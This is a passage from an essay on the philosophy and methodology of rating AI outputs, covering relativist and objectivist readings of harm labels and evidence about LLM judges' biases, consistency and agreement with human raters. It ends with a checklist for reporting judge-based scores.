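Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the fasting example, the 60 raters who favour the full plan could pretend to like the refusal better than the cautious reply. The cautious reply's count would fall from 70 to 40 per cent, and the full plan would win with 60. We can reject these labels without a theory of truth, because they are false by the standards of the people who gave them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the Median-of-MLEs, a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that leaves raters with little to gain from misreporting.

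A sincere rater with a vicious standard is harder to deal with. Suppose he labels a script for cheating pensioners out of their savings "helpful" and "harmless" because he believes people who can be fooled deserve to lose their money. His labels are accurate by his standard. The objection is that if truth is relative to standards, the developer has no grounds for refusing to train on them.

The relativist replies that the developer's grounds for acting come from its own standard, by which the script is harmful and the rater's label is false. Relativism doesn't require the developer to set that standard aside, or to find one the rater would accept, before it acts. A duty to do so would hold only by some standards, as would a duty of tolerance.

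The objector can answer that the rater can equally say, by his own standard, that the developer's label is false and its refusal is a mistake. As with the slaveholders, only an objectivist can say that the rater is wrong whatever anyone's standards are. But this gives the objectivist no practical advantage in dealing with the rater, who won't be moved by hearing that his standard is objectively mistaken. An objectivist developer, like a relativist one, also has to use its own judgement to decide which labels are mistaken.

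Some relativists think that not every standard can be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Wong argues that a morality has to make cooperation possible and allow people to flourish, and that human nature limits how it can do so. Several moralities can meet those conditions, often by ranking shared values differently, as Ana and Ben do with freedom and safety. A standard that permits robbing anyone who can be fooled would probably not meet those conditions. Relativists who give this reply concede something to objectivism, because the limits apply to people whether they accept them or not.

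The refusal is most awkward for a developer that has given its raters authority, because it can't promise to be bound by a representative panel and then discard the votes it dislikes. Coyne answers that a panel's discretion can have limits, and that its verdict must still express a reasonable view of what is harmful. A developer that wants such a limit should publish it before the panel votes.

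## What does the verdict of an LLM judge mean?

A developer may use a language model instead of a panel of people to rate outputs. Ana's "harmful" label on the fasting reply reflects her standard, but the same label from an LLM judge could reflect the rubric in the prompt, the developer's preferences, the text and ratings the model learned from, or the model's own standard.

### Whose standard is behind the label?

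A developer can test the rubric's influence by changing the rubric. Suppose one version counts fasting plans longer than two days as harmful, and another counts only those longer than seven. If the judge's label for a five-day plan changes from "harmful" to "not harmful" between the first version and the second, the rubric determines the label. If the label stays the same, something other than the rubric determines it.

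The standard behind an LLM judge's verdict often comes from the model's training. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) compared short and long definitions of categories such as harassment. They argue that when models from two companies are given the same short definition and label a conversation differently, the definition has a gap that each model has filled from its training.

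Training can also outweigh an explicit instruction. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, each written in response to a question, and told them not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. But when both proposals responded to the same question, the models' written justifications suggested that the question had driven 42 per cent of the choices. Deleting the question from the prompt raised the models' agreement with experts by 17 percentage points, although this test covered only 18 pairs.

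A developer's choice of judge brings the developer's standard into the verdicts. If a developer tries five models and keeps the one whose labels best match its staff's, that model's labels will tend to follow the staff's standard even if nobody has written it down.

It is harder to say when a standard is the model's own. Coming from training doesn't rule this out, since Ana's standard also came from somewhere, such as her upbringing or her work. Whether the model applies one standard consistently matters more.

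The accounts of what a verdict means treat these possibilities differently. For an objectivist, the fasting reply is harmful or it isn't, and the source of the judge's standard matters only as evidence of how often its labels are right. A contextualist has to identify the standard before the label can be true or false, and the developer can help by reporting "harmful under this rubric". Relativists think Ana can call the judge's label accurate and Ben can call it inaccurate, each by their own standard, without knowing how the model works. An expressivist has to say whose attitude the label expresses. If models have no attitudes, the label might still express the developer's, as a "No smoking" sign expresses the disapproval of whoever put it up.

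### Does a judge need a stable standard?

The order of two answers isn't a consideration on any sensible standard. But when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability that a model gave to one of them being better changed by up to 25 percentage points. A fall from 95 to 70 per cent wouldn't change which proposal the model chose, but a fall from 60 to 35 per cent would, and no set of weights could explain the choices both before and after the swap.

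Evidence is mixed on whether an LLM judge gives consistent scores when the same prompt is repeated. *Rating Roulette* found that judges' scores varied so much between runs that they were almost arbitrary in the worst case. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, however, the noise between two runs of one judge was only 0.095 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.439 between different judges. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Consistency is also a weak test of a judge, because one that always favoured the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

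People change their minds about close cases, so it would be unfair to demand perfect stability from a model. It is more reasonable to require that changes irrelevant to any standard, such as the order of answers, affect only close calls. Changes in the wording of the rubric are different, because a rubric is supposed to change the standard. For the same reason, it wasn't instability when most of the models that Baig and colleagues tested agreed less with experts without the rubric.

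If a judge fails this requirement, contextualists have a problem that relativists avoid. Contextualists evaluate a verdict's truth by the standard of whoever gives it. If the judge has no standard, they must borrow one from the rubric or the developer, or conclude that the label is neither true nor false. Relativists use the standard of whoever assesses the verdict, so they don't need the model to be an assessor. Ana can call the label accurate even if a coin toss produced it. But a label that is accurate by luck gives her no reason to believe it, so the judge's labels are useful to her only if it is reliable by her standard.

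### When several labels are defensible

Developers usually validate an LLM judge by its accuracy, often measured as how frequently it matches the majority of human raters. This measure can penalise a judge for applying a minority's standard well. Suppose again that 40 of 100 replies are harmful by Ana's standard and only 10 of those 40 by Ben's, and that most raters share Ben's. A judge that applies Ana's standard perfectly will match the majority on 70 replies, while one that labels every reply "not harmful" will match on 90.

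Majority labels also hide the uncertainty of individual raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies "rating indeterminacy", in which one rater finds more than one label reasonable because the context is missing or the criterion is vague. If raters must choose a single label, their answers don't show that they also found another label reasonable.

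Their alternative works as follows:

1. Ask each rater to select every label that could reasonably apply. This selection is the rater's response set.
2. For each output, calculate the share of response sets that include each label. The shares can add up to more than 100 per cent.
3. Prompt the LLM judge repeatedly with the same instructions and calculate its shares in the same way.
4. Score the judge by the average squared difference between its shares and the human ones.
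5. Let whoever uses the judge decide how to treat uncertain cases. A cautious moderator might block any reply that at least 60 per cent of raters could reasonably call harmful.

Suppose people and two LLM judges, K and L, rate the fasting reply. The people who find both labels reasonable choose "not harmful" if they have to pick one, while Judge K chooses "harmful" in such cases.

| | Only "harmful" is reasonable | Only "not harmful" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Says "harmful" when forced to choose | Includes "harmful" in the response set |
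|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge K | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge L | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

L's forced choices match people's exactly, while K's get the majority label wrong. But only K's response sets are identical to the people's. The moderator with the 60 per cent rule would block the reply based on the people's response sets or K's, but would let it through based on L's.

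Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone aren't enough to recover the response sets, however many raters take part, unless the task specifies what raters should do when both labels fit. A "maybe" option with clear instructions would meet this condition.

Guerdan and colleagues then compared ways of choosing a judge from nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They report that judges selected by conventional forced-choice methods performed as much as 31 per cent worse than those selected by response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered eight models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on forced choices for the toxicity task, but Claude's decisions to allow or block a comment were 30 per cent less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral's were.

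These figures depend on an assumption about how often people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values for this rate, taken from the LLM judges, which differed widely. On a task about fluent writing, the values ran from 0.1 to 0.53. When the assumed rate for people was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure worked nearly as well as response sets. The 31 per cent is therefore a worst case under assumed human behaviour, and a developer would need to collect real response sets to know its own loss. That needn't be expensive, because rating 100 items in both ways was enough to get most of the benefit in the experiments.

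Response sets also don't settle the dispute between Ana and Ben. If Ana accepts only "harmful" and Ben only "not harmful", their response sets are the same as their forced choices. The method records both labels, but the developer still has to decide which standard to follow.

### What the human ceiling in TASTE measures

Researchers often compare a judge's accuracy with the rate at which people agree with one another, and treat that rate as a ceiling. TASTE shows how many decisions go into such a figure.

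Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. To estimate how well another expert would do, they drew scores from the two researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first one. Those scores gave the same preference 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, and nearly all the other models' rates were within the range expected from guessing.

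The rate of human agreement depends heavily on which pairs the researchers kept. For proposals written for the same question, agreement was 53 per cent before discussion or filtering, and 68 per cent for confident judgements made after discussion. On the final benchmark, using only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals would have raised the estimate from 77 to 83 per cent. A model could score above 77 per cent by predicting the first researcher's preferences better than a colleague would.

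The experts also disagreed for several reasons. Using recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17 per cent of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 23 per cent to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21 per cent, the experts weighed or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is the closest parallel to the case of Ana and Ben.

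A model with a low score may still be applying a standard. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60 per cent come from the same runs, the model agreed with them on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, where guessing would have given about 9. A model that reliably favours the proposals experts reject has a consistent preference, here probably for proposals that answer the question closely.

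General ability didn't guarantee a good score either. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but both performed near chance on TASTE. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

In *TasteBench* (2026), 627 untrained consumers rated food products, and the median consumer agreed with the average of the other panellists about which of two products was better 65 per cent of the time. A model predicted the panel's average slightly better, reaching 66.1 per cent on the same kind of pairs. *TasteBench* estimated the ceiling at 82.5 per cent, based on how well two halves of the panel agreed. Many of the panellists liked different things, so it would be strange to conclude from their disagreement that they were bad at knowing what tastes good.

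*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether language models anticipate which research a community goes on to publish, and it interprets the score as agreement with the community's choices, not as a measure of merit. The researchers also asked experts to judge proposals that didn't match those choices, without telling them who had written each one. The experts thought the AI proposals were less feasible than the human ones. When an LLM judge's harm labels differ from the majority's, developers could likewise have people examine those cases before counting them all as errors.

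### Why do LLM judges agree with one another?

LLM judges often agree with one another more than people do. Berlin and Swanda gave three people and three models the same detailed written definitions, one of them over 300 lines long. Both groups labelled whether the user in each of 392 test conversations intended a given kind of harm. The table shows the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each group's labels were not unanimous.

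| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For non-violent crime, this is 118 of the 392 conversations for the people and 33 for the models. For harassment, the counts differed by only about two conversations.

One explanation is that the models applied the written rule more faithfully than the people did. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 conversations that most of the people labelled differently from most of the models. The people had often put a conversation in only one category, such as financial harm, although the task required a separate decision for every category. They had also flagged death threats with no identifiable target, contrary to the definition.

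In a further experiment on real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 conversations per 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition, but in only 0.4 per 1,000 when given the full definition. The extra detail shouldn't have made so much difference if the two models had agreed only because their training was similar.

However, the comparison with people wasn't quite fair. Berlin and Swanda had refined the definitions by running several models, finding where the models disagreed and rewriting the text. They used other conversations to do this, but the process still favoured wording that models interpret alike, and nobody did the same refinement for people. The models also considered one category at a time with the whole definition in view. People who could do the same might agree more often.

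Shared training better explains the agreement among models in *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories and identified 1,580 associations that appeared unusually often, such as Jewish characters working in finance. The same models and 247 people in the UK then rated from 1 to 5 whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. The models had no long definition to follow, but they disagreed with one another less than the people did.

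The models also differed from the people in similar ways, whichever company had made them. On average, they rated stereotypes about age, religion, income and education as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues call this a blind spot and attribute it to similar training data and methods. But they concede that their panel, which was about 90 per cent white, is one reference point and not a moral standard, so the differences don't necessarily mean that the models missed something. Some of the models' agreement may also come from the procedure. Each model rated every association three times and the researchers took the median, which removes noise that remains in a person's single rating.

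Models can also agree because they share a bias. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, an AICET project at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of feedback on faulty computer programs. Most nearly always accepted the feedback, whether or not it was correct. Such judges would usually agree with one another, but their errors aren't independent, so adding more of them would provide little further evidence.

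Detailed rules therefore seem to explain much of the agreement in the first study, and shared training seems to explain more of it in the second. But even in the first study, the rules left 191 disagreements among the three leading models on the real conversations. In most of those that Berlin and Swanda checked, each model had cited a different passage of the definition, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. That decision is partly a guess about who sends such messages and partly a judgement about which mistake is worse. Ana and Ben could disagree about which mistake is worse even with the definition in front of them.

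### When a benchmark replaces its judge

People who run benchmarks have to replace the judge when a company withdraws the old model or releases a better one. Suppose the old judge labelled 12 per cent of the replies from last year's chatbot harmful, and the new judge labels 18 per cent of the replies from this year's chatbot harmful. The chatbot may have become worse, or the new judge may be stricter. The developer can find out by having the new judge grade last year's saved replies. If it labels 24 per cent of them harmful, this year's chatbot is less harmful by the new judge's standard.

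A change in the judge's threshold for harm can reverse which of two chatbots has the higher harm rate, even if the old and new judges rank every individual reply identically. Suppose 30 of chatbot P's 100 replies score 3 for harm, 10 of chatbot Q's 100 replies score 8, and the rest score 0. If the old judge labels replies above 5 as harmful, P's rate is 0 per cent and Q's is 10 per cent. If a stricter new judge labels replies above 2 as harmful, P's rate rises to 30 per cent and Q's stays at 10 per cent. Different weights can also reverse the order, as in the gutter example.

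Both kinds of change are likely in practice. Le Jeune and colleagues found that Google's models gave more lenient harm ratings and most of OpenAI's gave harsher ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* reports rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.63 for five families of judge, so replacing one with another could also change which chatbots score highest. Averaging the ratings of judges from several companies reduces the influence of any one of them, but it won't remove a tendency they all share.

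Whether the developer should retract last year's 12 per cent figure raises the same question as Ben's March label. The problem is smaller if the developer originally reported that a named judge had labelled 12 per cent of replies harmful under a published rubric, because that claim remains true whichever account is correct.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, is a good model for reporting an LLM judge's verdicts. It names its main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and states the fixed order in which the judge receives the task, the reference solution and the answer. The judge doesn't know who wrote the answer. The researchers ran the judge three times, compared it with five other judges, and checked it against several human graders.

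For scores of harm or helpfulness to be comparable, a report should state:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The judge's exact version and settings | Judges differ in strictness and in what they weigh |
| The full prompt and rubric | A short definition leaves gaps that training fills |
| The order of answers, and whether the researchers tried both | Swapping two answers can change the choice |
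| The number of runs and how much the scores varied | One run can't show whether a grade is repeatable |
| The labels on offer, and what to do when several fit | Forced choices hide uncertainty |
| Who the human raters were, and how the researchers filtered and combined their labels | The human figure for TASTE depends on which pairs remain |
| Where to find the graded outputs | Others can grade them again with a new judge |
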